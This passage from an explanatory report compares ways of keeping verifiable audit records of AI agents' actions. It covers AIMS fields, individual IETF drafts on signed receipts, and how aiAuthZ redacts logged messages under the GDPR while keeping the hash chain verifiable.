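AIMS also lists seven fields that every audit record needs. They include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a record could satisfy the list without the door number. A guide to agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, calls for those details. AIMS is stricter about approvals, since a confirmation in the agent's own app does not count without a matching permission from an authorisation server.

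These drafts could borrow a distinction from older auditing standards. Zhao notes that the international standard ISA 315 separates completeness from occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened.

#### Individual drafts on signed receipts

Besides AIMS, individuals have submitted many drafts to the IETF on signed receipts for agents' actions. Most describe a small structured record of what an agent requested or did, with hashes of the inputs, a link to an earlier receipt, and a signature that anyone with the public key can check offline.

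The drafts differ mainly in who signs the receipt. In some, the agent's own software signs, which gives the verifier little more assurance than a self-kept log. In others, a gateway signs its decision to allow or refuse an action. For R17, such a receipt would prove that the gateway allowed the command for door 7, but not which door opened. A receipt signed by the service that carries out the action, here the door controller, comes closest to recording the event itself. Several drafts also require the receipt to be registered with a transparency service, as Sello does.

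The IETF has not endorsed any of these drafts. Anyone can submit one, so a supplier that advertises its receipt format as an IETF draft has shown only that someone submitted a document. A draft expires after six months unless the author renews it. The file name of a working group's draft begins with "draft-ietf", while that of an individual's draft usually contains the author's surname. On its page for an individual draft, the IETF warns that the draft "has no formal standing in the IETF standards process". The same caution applies to Mih's draft on checkpointed logs.

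### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and gives people the right to demand erasure in certain cases. R17's logs may contain badge numbers, camera detections and messages from supervisors. Deleting any of these records breaks a hash chain that covers it. The AI Act leaves this conflict partly open, since its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

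Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, proposes a way to delete the content and keep the chain. The system is a gateway that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls and logs every decision. The hash for row j of its log is, in simplified form,

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, j, Fⱼ)

where Fⱼ holds the decision and a hash of the content. As in Agent Flight Recorder, the chain does not cover the content itself, which the gateway stores separately in encrypted form. Suppose a supervisor sends the message "let badge 2217 through door 9":

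1. The gateway puts the hash of the message into Fⱼ and stores the encrypted message beside it.
2. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted message and marks the row as redacted. It keeps Fⱼ and hⱼ.
3. It adds a new row that records the redaction.
4. An auditor recomputes hⱼ from hⱼ₋₁, j and Fⱼ. The result matches, so the chain still verifies.

The auditor can see what the gateway decided and when somebody cleared the message. If the company cleared the messages from the night of the accident on the following morning, that would stand out.

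Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, which usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. In aiAuthZ, one master key protects all the sensitive content, and the redaction deletes the encrypted copy rather than the key. An old backup may still contain that copy, and the master key can decrypt it. If each record had its own key, the company could destroy that key and make every copy of the record unreadable, including those in backups.

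The remaining hash is a further weakness, because four-digit badge numbers and twenty doors allow only 200,000 messages of this form, few enough to try them all. Random padding prevents this if the company deletes the padding along with the message. But if the worker's lawyer later finds a copy of the message without the padding, she cannot prove that it is the one in the log.

aiAuthZ's software tests cover the redaction and pass, but Kodathala does not analyse whether the result legally counts as erasure. That depends partly on whether the remaining row is still personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every holder, because it matters whether the holder can identify the person. A witness with a single hash may hold no personal data, while the company may hold some because it has the list of badge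 holders. If Fⱼ also includes a user's name or number, the row still shows that this person requested something at a certain time, even after the message is deleted.

The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. These exceptions probably cover the records around the accident, but they are a weak justification for keeping records of every worker's movements for ten years in case somebody sues. A company could reasonably keep the chain and its checkpoints long term and the readable content for a much shorter time.

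aiAuthZ chooses what to redact by age, so an automatic pass could clear the messages about door 9 while the worker is still in hospital. The company would have to exempt that night's records before the next pass, and the worker's lawyer should demand this in writing as soon as she takes the case. She can also use the GDPR's right of access to request a copy of the worker's own data while it still exists.
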